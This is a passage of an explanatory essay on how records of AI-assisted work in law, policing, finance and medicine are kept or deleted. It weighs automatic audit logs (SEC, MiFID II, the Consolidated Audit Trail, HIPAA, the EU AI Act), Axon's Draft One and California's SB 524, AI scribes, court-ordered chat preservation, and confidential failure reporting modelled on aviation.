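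Relying on the signature also makes more sense for citations than for most professional work, because anyone with access to a legal database can check whether a case exists. A prosecutor reading a police report often can't check the officer's account this way, nor can a doctor reading a colleague's notes. In the clinic that Ojewale and colleagues imagined, the safety office would know whom to question if a clinician signed every visit note. But it would not know which notes the AI assistant had drafted, so it could not tell whether delays were more common after those visits.

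Defenders of the signature can reasonably reply that courts exist to decide cases, not to monitor software, and that a judge who needs to know about AI can ask. New York's policy allows this, as Mondaq's *The More Things Change, the More They Stay the Same* and Fox Rothschild's *AI in New York Litigation* both point out, and it spares everyone else the paperwork. Defenders could add that a one-line disclosure would not have explained the failure in Wyoming either. That is true, although a disclosure naming the tool would at least have let someone find the other briefs.

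Asking a lawyer about AI use later works only if somebody notices an error and the lawyer answers honestly. A federal judge in Colorado found a brief for Mike Lindell, the chief executive of MyPillow, full of misquotations and citations to nonexistent cases. She noted that one of his lawyers admitted using AI only when she asked about it. She might never have asked if the errors had been subtler.

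New York's courts have since issued a guide, in October 2026, that requires no disclosure but tells lawyers to verify every citation and keep a record of doing so, according to The Professions Cloud's *New York Courts' AI Guide for Attorneys* (2026). Paykin gives firms similar advice, so that they can prove they made a reasonable inquiry if an error slips through. A file of dated checks would be far better evidence of review than LoDuca's testimony was. But it records only what the lawyer did after the AI had produced its text. A lawyer could keep a perfect file and still delete the prompts and original draft that an investigator would need to find a fault in the tool.

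## The case for automatic records

A lawyer's prompts and original drafts usually survive only if the lawyer saves them. Supporters of automatic records want the software to save them during the work, without anyone having to decide that a particular prompt matters. The audit trail that Ojewale and colleagues proposed is one version of this idea.

People leave poor records for different reasons. Nobody kept a complete set of the prompts that picked an expert witness's documents, perhaps because nobody expected a judge to ask for them. Alan Tillman misjudged what counted as giving Codex a file. One of Mike Lindell's lawyers didn't admit using AI until the judge asked. A disclosure rule depends on people remembering what they did, understanding the rule and being honest, all before anything has visibly gone wrong. An automatic log avoids relying on people in these ways, provided they did the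 work in software that keeps one.

Several industries already rely on automatic records, under rules that mostly predate generative AI. The table covers the main rules in finance and medicine, and the EU's new law on AI.

| Rules | What the record captures | Who holds it | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 17a-4 (US brokers) | Business records and, under one option, every change to them | The broker | Typically three or six years |
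| MiFID II and MiFIR (EU investment firms) | Each trade, with a code for the person or algorithm behind it | The firm; its national regulator receives a report | Five years at the firm |
| Consolidated Audit Trail (US stocks and options) | Each order from receipt to execution or cancellation | A central database run on behalf of the exchanges and FINRA | Three years for most data |
| HIPAA Security Rule (US health care) | Activity in systems that hold patient information | The hospital, clinic or insurer | No period set specifically for audit logs |
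| EU AI Act (high-risk AI) | Events while the system is running | The provider and the deployer, each for the logs it controls | At least six months |

### Brokers' records and the altered memo

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, specifies in Rule 17a-4 which business records brokers must keep. The rule mostly sorts records by purpose, regardless of the technology that produced them. The version in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) lists sales scripts, trial balances and internal audit working papers, among other records. OriginStamp, a software vendor, says the typical retention period is three years for most records and six for central books and customer files.

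For many years, brokers who stored these records electronically had to use a "write once, read many" (WORM) format, which prevents anyone from overwriting or deleting a file. Amendments published in November 2022 allow brokers to instead use a system that permits changes, if it also keeps a complete, time-stamped audit trail (SEC, 2022).

According to the SEC, this audit trail must include every modification and deletion, the date and time of each action and, "if applicable", the identity of the individual responsible. It must also include any other information needed to authenticate the record and re-create the original. If a broker rewrites a memo about a risky investment after the customer complains, the firm can keep the new version, but an investigator must be able to recover the old one and find out who changed it and when.

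This rule would be very useful for AI-assisted work, but the original record it protects may not be the AI's original draft. If a broker asks a chatbot for an email to a client, corrects the text in the chat window and pastes it into the firm's email system, the email's audit trail starts with the pasted version. The AI's earlier wording would survive only if the firm kept the chat as well. The rule also has a smaller gap when an AI agent edits a record by itself. The SEC's list requires the identity of an "individual", so the trail might show the change but not which AI system made it.

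### A code for the algorithm

EU rules require a more direct record of what made a decision. Since January 2018, MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, and its companion regulation MiFIR have required investment firms to report their trades to a national regulator by the end of the next working day. Under technical standards adopted in 2016, the report has one field for the code of the person or algorithm that made the investment decision, if it was made within the firm, and another for the code of the person or algorithm that carried out the trade. Firms must give each algorithm its own code, use it consistently and never reuse it for another algorithm.

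A regulator who finds a fault in one algorithm can therefore look up the other trades tagged with its code. Nobody could search court filings this way for briefs written with MX2.law, the tool that produced the fabricated cases in Wyoming.

The codes suit a trading program better than they would suit a professional working with a chatbot. If a person and an algorithm both helped carry out a trade, the firm decides which was primarily responsible, using criteria it set in advance, and reports only that one. A similar field on a legal brief would name either the lawyer or the AI, but an investigator would want to know what each had contributed. A language model can also behave differently after its provider updates it, even if the firm using it has changed nothing, so a code for the product would need a version number too.

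MiFID II also requires firms to synchronize their clocks, because investigators can put records from different firms in order only if the clocks agree. Automated traders can send many orders within a thousandth of a second, so the original technical standard required firms using high-frequency algorithms to keep their clocks within 100 microseconds (millionths of a second) of Coordinated Universal Time. The limit for trades agreed by voice was one second. Most AI-assisted documents need far less precision, and the date alone would have been enough for Schwartz's undated screenshots in Mata.

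### One database for the whole market

The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) combines records of orders from across the US stock and options markets. As SEC chair, Gensler (2023) recalled that the agency had proposed the system three weeks after the 2010 flash crash, when regulators had no consolidated order data readily available.

An order to buy shares may pass through several companies. A customer's broker might send it to a second broker, who sends it to an exchange. The exchange might fill part of the order before the customer cancels the rest. Each company reports its part to the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) under its own identifier. As the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) explains, the CAT links these identifiers in a "daisy chain" and gives the whole sequence a single number. An investigator can then follow the order without asking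 each company for its records and matching them by hand. The SEC described that older method as slow and prone to error.

The Consolidated Audit Trail includes orders that never became trades. An older system, the electronic blue sheets, covers only completed trades, so it can't show spoofing, in which a trader places orders to mislead others and cancels them before anyone accepts. Keeping only the final version of an AI-assisted document creates a similar problem. A police report wouldn't show that the software had suggested three accounts of an arrest and the officer had rejected two. The rejected accounts might matter to a defence lawyer as much as the one the officer kept.

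The system was completed in July 2024, twelve years after the SEC adopted the rule, and the SEC has since been cutting it back. An amendment of March 27, 2026 lets the operators delete all data more than three years old, according to the SEC announcement reprinted in Mondo Visione's *SEC Approves Amendment To NMS Plan* (2026). The retention period was originally six years and had already fallen to five, according to Palikaras's public comment on the change, *Consolidated Audit Trail Data Retention and Cost Optimization*.

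Some data can be deleted much sooner. FindKnowDo's *SEC Approves CAT NMS Plan Amendments to Reduce Costs* reports a six-month retention period for quotes from options market makers, the firms that continuously offer to buy and sell options. The exchanges also no longer have to report messages that they rejected. This saves money but makes near misses harder to study, because a rejected message can be a sign of one, such as when an exchange happens to refuse orders from a faulty program.

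On November 20, 2026, the SEC proposed to take over the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). It would rescind the rule that makes the exchanges run the system, and would pay for the system with money from Congress, according to Randall's *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs* (2026). Brokers and exchanges would report substantially the same information they do now. The proposal would also require firms to keep most of their business clocks within 50 milliseconds of federal time standards and to keep logs of their clock checks for at least three years, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). The public can comment until January 25, 2027, and the SEC has given no date for a final rule.

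### What FINRA suggests for AI

None of these financial rules was written for chatbots, but FINRA, the industry body that oversees US brokers, addresses generative AI in its 2026 report on regulatory oversight. That part of the report, FINRA's *GenAI*, suggests that firms monitor prompts and outputs, which "may include storing prompt and output logs for accountability and troubleshooting." It also mentions tracking which model version the firm used and when.

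FINRA offers this as advice, in a list of things that firms "may want to consider", and a firm wouldn't break a rule merely by ignoring it. But FINRA also reminds firms that their existing duties, including recordkeeping, apply when they use generative AI. If a prompt or an output counts as a business record under Rule 17a-4, the broker has to keep it regardless of how FINRA words its suggestions. Deciding which ones count is difficult, and FINRA's list doesn't settle it.

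FINRA found that the most common use of generative AI among its members was summarising documents and extracting information from them. Even a complete log of prompts and outputs might not be enough to investigate a mistake in this kind of work. If an employee asks an AI to summarise "the latest client agreement" and the summary leaves out an important condition, an investigator needs the agreement as it stood that day to see the omission. The log would have to include the document or identify the exact version.

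FINRA also suggests that firms consider how to track AI agents' actions and decisions. It warns that tasks with many steps can make outcomes hard to trace. A log of only the user's prompts and the agent's final report would leave out most of what the agent did in between.

### Who opened the chart

Hospitals in the United States already log much of what their staff do on computers. The Security Rule under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, requires health-care providers and insurers to record and examine activity in systems that hold electronic patient information. The federal certification programme for health-record software has also required products to record who viewed or changed a patient's data, and when.

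Regulators wanted these logs mainly for privacy and security, but the logs have become important in malpractice cases. Lawyers and expert witnesses can use them to work out who took part in a patient's care, what each person could have known at a given time, and whether somebody altered the chart afterwards. If a doctor claims never to have received an abnormal test result, the log may show that someone opened it from the doctor's account at 2:10 in the afternoon. The log can't show whether the doctor read the result properly, or whether a colleague was using the account.

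The logs can also help show whether the software contributed to an error, for instance through a confusing screen or an automated warning. But the Security Rule doesn't list the events a hospital must log, so it doesn't specifically require a record that an AI suggestion appeared on a clinician's screen. Whether such a record exists depends on the product and how the hospital has set it up.

Automatic records would make a large difference in the clinic that Ojewale and colleagues imagined. An ordinary access log might show that a clinician opened a visit note at 3:00 and signed it at 3:01, but it wouldn't show how much of the note the AI assistant had written. If the assistant had suggested a follow-up test and the clinician had dismissed the suggestion, the signed note might not mention it.

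Even a basic log would help with the unlabelled AI-drafted messages that California lets clinics send to patients. If it recorded that a provider approved a draft four seconds after it arrived, an investigator would have good reason to doubt the provider's review.

HIPAA is unclear about how long audit logs must be kept. Its Security Rule requires organisations to keep certain documentation for six years, but it doesn't say that this includes every entry in an audit log. A hospital that deletes its logs sooner may have no way to check the charts it kept.

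### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is the only law in the table written specifically for AI. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. *EU AI Act* (2025), by the German technical association VDE, lists three purposes for these logs. They should help identify risks or substantial changes to the system, let the provider follow its performance after release, and let the deployer monitor its operation.

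Articles 19 and 26(6) require providers and deployers, respectively, to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. Six months would have been long enough in Mata, but it is short for medicine. Germany's ordinary limitation period for civil claims is three years, so a hospital that kept only the minimum could have deleted the logs long before a patient sued. The hospital ought to keep them longer, since the period has to suit the purpose, but the Act doesn't specify how much longer.

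An amendment called the Digital Omnibus has postponed these duties, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026. They now begin on December 2, 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as assessing a person's creditworthiness, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as some medical devices.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act, which requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically, won't cover much of the AI use that has caused trouble in court. The Act's list of high-risk systems includes AI that helps judges research and interpret the law, but not a lawyer's own research tool. A European lawyer could still use a chatbot for a brief, as Steven Schwartz did in Mata v. Avianca, without Article 12 applying.

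The Act's logging rules are most specific for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera against a database. According to VDE, the logs must record when each use started and ended, which database the system checked, what input led to a match, and who verified the result. Such a record is better evidence of who did the checking than LoDuca's testimony in Mata. Providers of other high-risk systems have much more freedom to decide which events to log.

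An international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, is meant to help people decide what AI systems should log. The draft that VDE describes calls for logging during routine operation, during automated checks and when a person intervenes. It covers error codes, their severity, failed operations, retries and recovery steps, along with times and, where privacy allows, user identities.

This list suits failures that the system can detect. ChatGPT produced *Varghese* without any failed operation or error code. An investigator would need the prompt and the output, but a provider might not treat those as relevant events. The draft also sets no fixed format, although an annex offers a sample. This makes the draft easier to apply to very different products, but logs from two suppliers may be hard to combine. The CAT's linked identifiers were designed to solve that problem.

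The standard was still unfinished in the latest listings. National bodies voted on the draft between November 18, 2025 and February 10, 2026, according to the dates printed on ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). In June, Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* that the standard had reached the final-draft stage. The German standards body DIN still listed the German version as a project in November, in its entry *Artificial intelligence*, and StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* listed a final draft in early December. A companion European standard, prEN 18229-1, was at an earlier stage in June. Smith explains that a company that follows the European standards is meant to be presumed to comply with the Act, so companies have a strong reason to wait for them.

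### Cost, volume and surveillance

The CAT is the best evidence for people who think automatic records cost too much. In 2016 the SEC expected it to cost about $55.8 million a year to run. The exchanges' original budget for 2025 was more than $248 million, and after several rounds of cuts the 2026 budget was still about $156 million. SEC Chairman Paul Atkins said the costs had "ballooned beyond belief", as Randall reports.

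Volume explains much of this. The 2016 plan projected about 14.6 trillion records a year, but the CAT took in 154 trillion events in 2024. The 2025 budget divided by that number is about $1.60 per million events, excluding what brokers spend on their own reporting systems.

An organisation logging its own AI use would face a much smaller task. If 1,000 lawyers each sent 50 prompts every working day, they would produce about 12.6 million exchanges a year. In 2024, the CAT received that many events, on average, in about half a second of normal trading hours. A chatbot exchange can be far larger than a trading event, especially if it includes documents, and one request to an AI agent may lead to thousands of logged steps. Even so, the CAT's bill is a poor guide to what a law firm would pay to store its own chats.

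The CAT is a better guide to the cost of connecting records from different organisations, because it has to process reports from the whole market to strict deadlines and join them into complete orders. If ten law firms had filed invented quotations because of the same faulty update, each firm's logs would help to explain its own brief, but somebody would have to compare the logs to find the common cause. If investigators requested the relevant logs only after serious failures, this would be slower than using a central database but much cheaper.

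The securities industry's objections are mostly about who runs and pays for the CAT. In *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*, SIFMA, a trade association for brokers and banks, complains of cost overruns and privacy risks and asks the SEC to fund the system through Congress, but it doesn't ask regulators to stop tracking orders.

A large log is easier to use if investigators can search it by date, user or document after something goes wrong, instead of reading millions of prompts. Deleting entries to save space is riskier than keeping them all, because whoever chooses what to delete has to guess which failures people will later want to investigate.

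The hardest objection to answer is that automatic records allow surveillance. A trading record shows what somebody did in a market, while a prompt may show what they didn't know or an idea they rejected a minute later. A junior doctor might ask a chatbot a basic question to avoid asking a senior colleague. If the hospital stores every question under the doctor's name, managers could use the log to judge the doctor's competence, and the doctor might stop asking or switch to a personal account that the hospital can't see.

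Investors raised a similar objection to the CAT. The American Securities Association called it "a honeypot of sensitive investor information", and a lapse in the SEC's own handling of sensitive data added to the pressure. In January 2026 the SEC ended the requirement to collect customers' names, addresses and birth years. The CAT still gives each customer a code, so regulators can follow one person's trading across several brokers, but they must ask a broker to find out who that person is.

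An employer could store AI logs in the same way, replacing names with codes and allowing only an investigator to match the two after an incident. The draft of ISO/IEC 24970 also calls for organisations to control who can read, change or delete logs. But codes would protect staff less well than they protect investors. In a clinic with four doctors, a prompt about a particular patient could identify who wrote it, and the employer would normally hold the list of names.

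## The case for keeping fewer records

Replacing names with codes still leaves every prompt in storage, where a hacker, a manager or an opposing lawyer might get hold of it. Some professionals and some companies that sell them AI tools would rather keep much less and delete the rest once the document is finished.

One argument for keeping fewer records is that an AI's draft can be mistaken for the professional's own earlier account. Suppose software listens to a recording of an arrest and writes that the suspect was calm, and the officer changes "calm" to "agitated". If the draft is kept, a defence lawyer can read both versions in court and suggest that the officer's story changed, even though the officer never called the suspect calm. A doctor who corrects an AI's summary of a consultation takes the same risk, and professionals who correct drafts more carefully would leave more of these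 apparent contradictions on record.

Drafts and transcripts contain private details about victims, witnesses and patients, and any extra copy can leak or reach an opponent through discovery. US law leaves some room to delete such records before a dispute arises. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a court can penalise a party for losing electronic records only if the party should have kept them for a lawsuit that had begun or that it could foresee. A company that routinely deletes its chats after 30 days doesn't break that rule if it has no reason to expect a case. Brokers have less freedom, because the SEC's Rule 17a-4 makes them keep business records whether or not anyone is suing.

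### Draft One's missing drafts

Axon built Draft One, its police-report software, around this view. A variant of ChatGPT writes the narrative from a transcript of the body-camera audio, leaving bracketed gaps for the officer to fill. In 2025, the officer edited the narrative, signed an acknowledgement and, in many departments, pasted the text into a separate records system. The AI's draft disappeared when the officer closed the window.

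At a roundtable about Axon's Draft One, someone asked whether it was possible to see afterwards which parts of a report the AI had suggested. Axon's senior product manager for generative AI replied, "We don't store the original draft and that's by design," because "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police departments and attorneys' offices. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, published his answer in July 2025 in its investigation of the product.

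The headaches he had in mind come from defendants' rights. Since *Brady v. Maryland* in 1963, US prosecutors have had to give the defence any material evidence that favours the accused. If the AI's draft said that a suspect "backed away" and the final report said "stepped forward", the draft might be such evidence. If the draft isn't kept, police and prosecutors don't have to review it or hand it over, but the defendant loses evidence that might have helped and never finds out that it existed.

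Another Axon employee defended the policy by pointing out that officers don't have to save every version of a report they write in a word processor. EFF replied that a word processor holds one person's work, while Draft One combines the work of an officer and a company's software. EFF's argument is stronger. A sentence that an officer writes and deletes comes from that officer's own memory, but a false sentence from Draft One may come from a fault that affects other reports too, and anyone looking for the fault would need the drafts. The word processor comparison is much fairer for the officer's later edits.

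EFF obtained public records from dozens of police agencies, along with Axon's manuals. It found that a department could export a log for one police report or one officer, showing that the officer had requested a draft and signed the acknowledgement, but it found no way to export a list of every report written with Draft One. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, had these audit logs, but when EFF asked them for such a list, they answered that the reports "are not searchable". The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office in Florida could count its reports because it required a one-line disclosure at the bottom of each one. A search for the words "draft one" found more than 3,000 from about four months.

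The police in Frederick, Colorado, had the same trouble when a Politico journalist requested their AI-assisted reports in August 2024. Axon's representative first told them that the software had no filter for such reports and that "this wasn't a scenario we anticipated needing to make easy." The representative then wrote that Axon tracked internally which reports used Draft One, and exported the data, which the police didn't have themselves.

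EFF opposes AI-written police reports altogether, and it concluded that Axon had deliberately designed Draft One to avoid audits. The product manager's answer supports a slightly narrower claim, that Axon wanted to spare its customers from having to disclose drafts, though the design would hinder an auditor just as much whichever motive Axon had.

### What California requires

State Senator Jesse Arreguín introduced SB 524 in February 2025, with the California Public Defenders Association as its sponsor. The original bill, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 524* (2025), would have made police keep every draft of an AI-assisted report and every change to it. Police organisations objected, including the Peace Officers Research Association of California, which lobbies for police unions. It argued that a mistake in saving drafts could look deliberate and lead to accusations that an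 officer had falsified a report, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 524* (2025). The association also objected to the storage and labour costs.

Lawmakers narrowed the bill, and the governor signed it on October 10, 2025. The association's president, Brian Marvel, welcomed the changes, saying the original bill would have "created broad liability" (KVPR, *New state law requires additional safeguards when police use generative AI*, 2025). The table compares the original bill, the enacted law (GovBuddy, *SB 524*, 2025) and what Draft One can now save (Axon, *Draft One User Guide*, 2026).

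| Record | Original bill | Law since January 1, 2026 | Draft One with draft retention switched on |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's first draft | Required | Required for as long as the agency keeps the official report | Saved |
| Later drafts and edits | Required | Not required | Not saved |
| Who used the AI | Required | Required | In the audit trail |
| Who changed the report | Required | Not required | The audit trail names whoever requested the draft and whoever signed for it |
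| Recordings used | Video | Video and audio | Identified in the audit trail |
| What the officer typed or dictated to the AI | Not listed | Not listed | Not saved, though the audit trail notes that the officer added something |

The law also requires each AI-assisted report to name every AI program used and to state that AI wrote it fully or in part. The officer must sign to verify that they reviewed the contents and that the facts are true.

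SB 524 addresses the problem of the "calm" suspect by providing that, except for the signed report, a draft created with AI "shall not constitute an officer's statement". A defence lawyer can still use the draft to show what the software wrote, but should find it much harder to present those words as the officer's own account. This is better than deleting the draft, because it protects the officer and preserves the evidence of the software's error.

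Cost looks like a weak reason to keep fewer records. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 524* (2025) repeats an estimate that the state's roughly 600 law enforcement agencies might together spend more than $150,000 on new policies and on making their tools comply. A total close to that figure would be about $250 per agency. Storing the drafts can't add much, since Draft One's longest setting produces 600 to 800 words and the departments already store the video.

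Privacy is a more serious concern. The Assembly committee worried that a supplier might reuse body-camera recordings, for example to train facial recognition software. The law therefore bars suppliers from selling or sharing what police give them to process, or using it for anything except the agency's own purposes or a court order. A separate clause lets them access the data to fix faults, reduce bias, improve accuracy or refine the system, and "refine" could cover a great deal. But deleting the AI's draft would do little to protect the people in the recording, because the police keep the recording anyway and it reveals far more than the draft.

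### Draft One under the new law

While lawmakers were debating the bill, its supporters disagreed about whether Draft One, the leading product, could comply. The public defenders told the Assembly committee that Draft One already had everything the bill required and that departments would only have to adjust its settings. EFF said Draft One could not comply because it saved no first draft, and after the signing it suggested that departments might have to preserve the drafts themselves or drop the product. EFF was right about the software at the time. Later in October, a spokesperson for the Fresno police told KVPR that Draft One already produced the audit trail, but the department was still working with Axon on a way to store the first draft.

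Axon scheduled a draft-retention feature for December 2025. According to the May 2026 version of its guide, the feature is off by default so that Draft One doesn't start storing drafts before a department has updated its policies. That default is sensible in a state that doesn't require departments to keep drafts. In California, however, a department that leaves the feature off and doesn't save drafts another way breaks the law each time an officer files a report written with Draft One.

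When the setting is on, Axon saves the narrative as it was before the officer inserted it into the report and began editing. An investigator can compare it with the signed version to see everything that changed overall, but not when each change was made or whether the officer first wrote something else and then replaced it. Those missing details hardly matter for finding faults in the software.

The officer's input to the AI matters more. Before Draft One writes anything, officers can type or dictate extra details, which the software works into the narrative. Axon doesn't store those details. Suppose the saved draft describes a driver as smelling of alcohol, but nobody mentions a smell on the recording. The officer may have added that detail or the AI may have invented it, and the draft doesn't show which. SB 524 defines a first draft as one "produced solely by artificial intelligence", which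 fits poorly when the text may include an officer's notes.

Departments can also lose drafts after saving them. An optional setting in Axon's software automatically deletes a draft once the department has deleted all the recordings used to write it. California requires departments to keep the draft as long as the official report, so with the setting on, a department that keeps reports longer than video would delete drafts it must keep. Axon's guide warns such departments to leave the setting off. Axon Records, the company's system for police reports, also deletes the entire original draft if a department redacts a narrative while partly sealing an incident, unless somebody has downloaded the draft first.

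Axon has fixed the problem Lafayette had. Its guide now describes a report of Draft One use by all of a department's officers, which EFF did not find in 2025.

There is little evidence that California's police are complying with SB 524. In December 2025, the San Diego Police Department (2025) issued an order that bars staff from using any AI program the department hasn't approved and says the department will retain AI-assisted reports in accordance with the new law. Axon's guide shows that a department using Draft One can save the drafts. Neither document shows how many departments are saving them, and the law names no penalty for failing to do so. Anyone could check by filing public records requests that ask each department how many AI-assisted reports it has filed since January 1 and how many first drafts it holds, then comparing the two numbers.

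### What prosecutors ask for

Axon wanted to spare prosecutors, among others, from extra disclosure, but some prosecutors have refused AI-assisted reports. In 2024 the prosecutor's office for King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, told police that it would not accept any narrative produced with AI's help. Daniel Clark wrote in the office's email, which GeekWire published, that the office hoped such reports would become reliable in the near future.

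On October 29, 2026, a state trooper in Maricopa County, Arizona, arrested Anthony Quidera on suspicion of drunk driving, after allegedly seeing him drive at more than 100 miles per hour. The trooper's statement ended by disclosing "assistance from Truleo AI", a competitor of Draft One, and added that the content reflected the officer's own observations. Henderson's *Judge releases DUI suspect after reading AI-assisted police report disclosure* (2026) reports that court commissioner Daniel Fenzel said he was "unable to meaningfully weigh" whether AI had written the allegations. He found he could not determine probable cause, the legal basis for holding a suspect, and released Quidera, who then missed his next court date. Fenzel said the case could still go ahead, according to ABC News' *DUI suspect released after officer used AI in arrest report* (2026).

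A lawyer for the state police told ABC News that the trooper is still each report's author and must check the AI's draft against the video. Fenzel could not tell whether this trooper had done so. If the department had saved the draft, the prosecutor could have offered it to Fenzel, who could have seen which allegations the trooper had added or corrected.

On November 10 the Maricopa County Attorney's Office emailed police agencies about AI use in police reports, as Grigg (2026) reported in *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives*. The office conceded in the email that prosecutors did not know exactly what judges wanted, according to The Phoenix Focal's *Maricopa County Attorney's Office Issues AI Disclosure Guidance* (2026). It offered a template in which the officer declares that AI served "solely as an administrative writing aid" for tasks such as grammar and organisation,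 and that all the facts came from the officer's own investigation.

The template asks officers for more assurances but no additional evidence. Quidera's trooper had already given a similar assurance. The template could also lead officers to sign something untrue. Police in Gilbert, a town in the same county, use Draft One, which writes the full first draft of the narrative. An officer who described that as help with grammar and organisation would be badly understating the tool's role.

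Two days after the email, Gilbert police arrested a woman following a domestic disturbance, and their report included Draft One's standard acknowledgement. Fenzel found no probable cause for the felony charge, mainly because the narrative described no specific threats. He let the misdemeanour charges stand, but noted that the evidence had limited weight because he knew little about how much the AI had contributed. So he did not treat AI use as making a report unusable.

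Fenzel is one commissioner, and other judges don't have to follow him. Still, his rulings count against the idea that keeping fewer records leads to fewer problems. Prosecutors carry the burden of proof, so they may lose when nobody can tell what the AI wrote. In Michigan, where a small but growing number of police departments use such tools, the Wayne County prosecutor has warned officers to "be cautious" (Jones, 2026, *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports*).

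### Medical scribes

An AI scribe records a medical consultation, transcribes it and drafts the clinician's note. Health systems have to decide which of the resulting audio, transcript, draft and technical logs belong in the patient's legal record.

Some suppliers have decided for professionals that certain records won't be kept. Nabla, a French company whose scribe used the speech-recognition model Whisper, told the Associated Press in 2024 that it erased the original audio for data safety reasons. Whisper was known to insert sentences that nobody had spoken. Without the audio, a doctor who suspected an invented sentence could have checked the transcript only against memory.

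The Assembly committee's analysis of SB 524 includes an example of what such deletion could hide. A health worker had testified to California lawmakers that an AI system described an HIV-positive patient as an intravenous drug user after the patient mentioned "pine needles" in the yard. Anyone who reads the transcript can see the mistake, but a reader who had only the note would see a plausible and damaging statement about the patient, with no sign that it was false.

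Keeping the audio, however, puts privacy at risk. Patients tell doctors things they would not want anyone else to hear, and a recording also captures what they say about their relatives. A stolen archive of recordings would be far worse than a stolen archive of notes. One compromise would be to keep the audio until the clinician has signed the note and the patient has had time to read and dispute it, and then keep only the transcript and the AI's draft. Someone who checked the audio before it was deleted could catch an error like the pine needles, but this would not help with an invented sentence discovered a year later.

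Two lawyers at Epstein Becker Green, a firm that advises health systems, have proposed keeping AI records separate from patient records. Alaap Shah would put content that a clinician has reviewed into the patient record, handle drafts and AI advice under the organisation's retention policy, and keep system logs and confidence scores in separate technical files. Jim Flynn warns that keeping too much creates its own litigation risk and that excess AI artifacts "muddy" the clinical narrative.

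Shah's separation makes sense for patient care, since a doctor reading a chart in an emergency shouldn't have to scroll past confidence scores. It does less to ease the fear of lawsuits, because a patient who sues can ask for the technical files as well as the chart. Each note and its log would also need a shared identifier, because an investigation would be harder if the hospital couldn't match them. Drafts are the weak point, because a hospital could follow Shah's advice fully and still delete them after a week. In the clinic that Ojewale and colleagues imagined, the safety office noticed the delays only months after the rollout, when most of the drafts would have been gone under such a policy.

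### Chat logs in court

A court can order an AI company to keep chats that users have deleted. In May 2025, in the copyright case that *The New York Times* brought against OpenAI, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT outputs that it would normally have deleted, including conversations deleted by users. The newspaper wanted to know whether people were using ChatGPT to access its articles, and feared that the evidence was being lost. OpenAI objected that the order overrode its users' privacy choices, but the district judge upheld it. The duty to keep new conversations ended that September.

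In a lawsuit brought by newspapers, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations even if users deleted them. The users were not parties to the case, and most had nothing to do with newspapers. If a doctor had asked ChatGPT about a patient and then deleted the conversation, it could have been among the preserved data. The order did not reach business customers with a zero-data-retention agreement, because OpenAI stored none of their data. The episode is the best evidence for people who want fewer records, because a company can keep a promise to delete data later only if no court intervenes first.

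OpenAI stored the preserved conversations separately and restricted access to them. When the court later ordered it to hand over a sample of 20 million conversations, it first had to remove identifying details. These protections reduce the harm, but a conversation's contents can identify someone even without a name.

A different worry is that prosecutors may get to read a person's exchanges with an AI, as they did in *United States v. Heppner*, where the defendant had used Claude. Judge Rakoff held that Heppner could not have expected the exchanges to stay confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to disclose user data to others, including the government. The protection for work prepared for a lawsuit did not apply because Heppner had acted on his own initiative. Rakoff suggested that the outcome might have been different if Heppner's lawyers had told him to use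 Claude.

Heppner would have been better off if the exchanges had never existed. But he already expected to be charged when he wrote them, and destroying them then could have exposed him to prosecution for obstructing justice. His case is a reason to be careful about which service one uses and on whose instructions. It is a much weaker reason for routine deletion, which has to happen before anyone expects trouble.

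Lawyers are in a stronger position than Heppner was. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, authors sued over the use of their books, and OpenAI demanded the ChatGPT tests their lawyers had run before filing. In August 2024 Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín ruled that the lawyers could withhold the prompts their complaint had not relied on, because the prompts revealed their thinking about the case. She is one of the two California judges who advised lawyers to keep every prompt they use for a filing. A lawyer in her court who follows that advice still has good grounds for refusing to show an opponent most of the prompts.

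## The case for confidential failure reports

Deleting drafts and prompts protects professionals because it leaves less evidence to use against them. Supporters of confidential reporting want to protect professionals while keeping the information. They would let professionals describe their own mistakes to someone who can't punish them, and would bar courts and regulators from using those descriptions. They argue that few people will give a full account without these protections.

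Logs leave out most of the reasons for a mistake. A log might show that a doctor approved an AI-drafted message after four seconds, but not that she was covering for two absent colleagues, or that she had stopped reading the drafts because they were nearly always right. In Mata, the court learned about the Fastcase billing error from Schwartz's lawyers, who were trying to save him from sanctions. People who explain themselves only under threat of punishment have good reason to leave out whatever might hurt their case.

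### How pilots report their own mistakes

On December 1, 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, descended too early while approaching Dulles Airport in Virginia and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning TWA's. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) grew out of that failure and began operating in April 1976, as NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts.

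The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, funds the system but doesn't run it. According to *ASRS*, a paper NASA produced soon after the system's 25th anniversary, the FAA realised that pilots would not trust a system run by the agency that could penalise them. It asked NASA, which has no power over pilots, to receive the reports.

A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude, for example, can fill in a form online or on paper. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen the report within five working days, and an analyst may telephone the pilot with questions. If the report describes a hazard, NASA can send a warning, without names, to whoever can fix it. After one warning in 2023, a representative of Los Angeles airport promised to enlarge and move a painted X so that pilots wouldn't mistake the pavement there for part of the taxiway.

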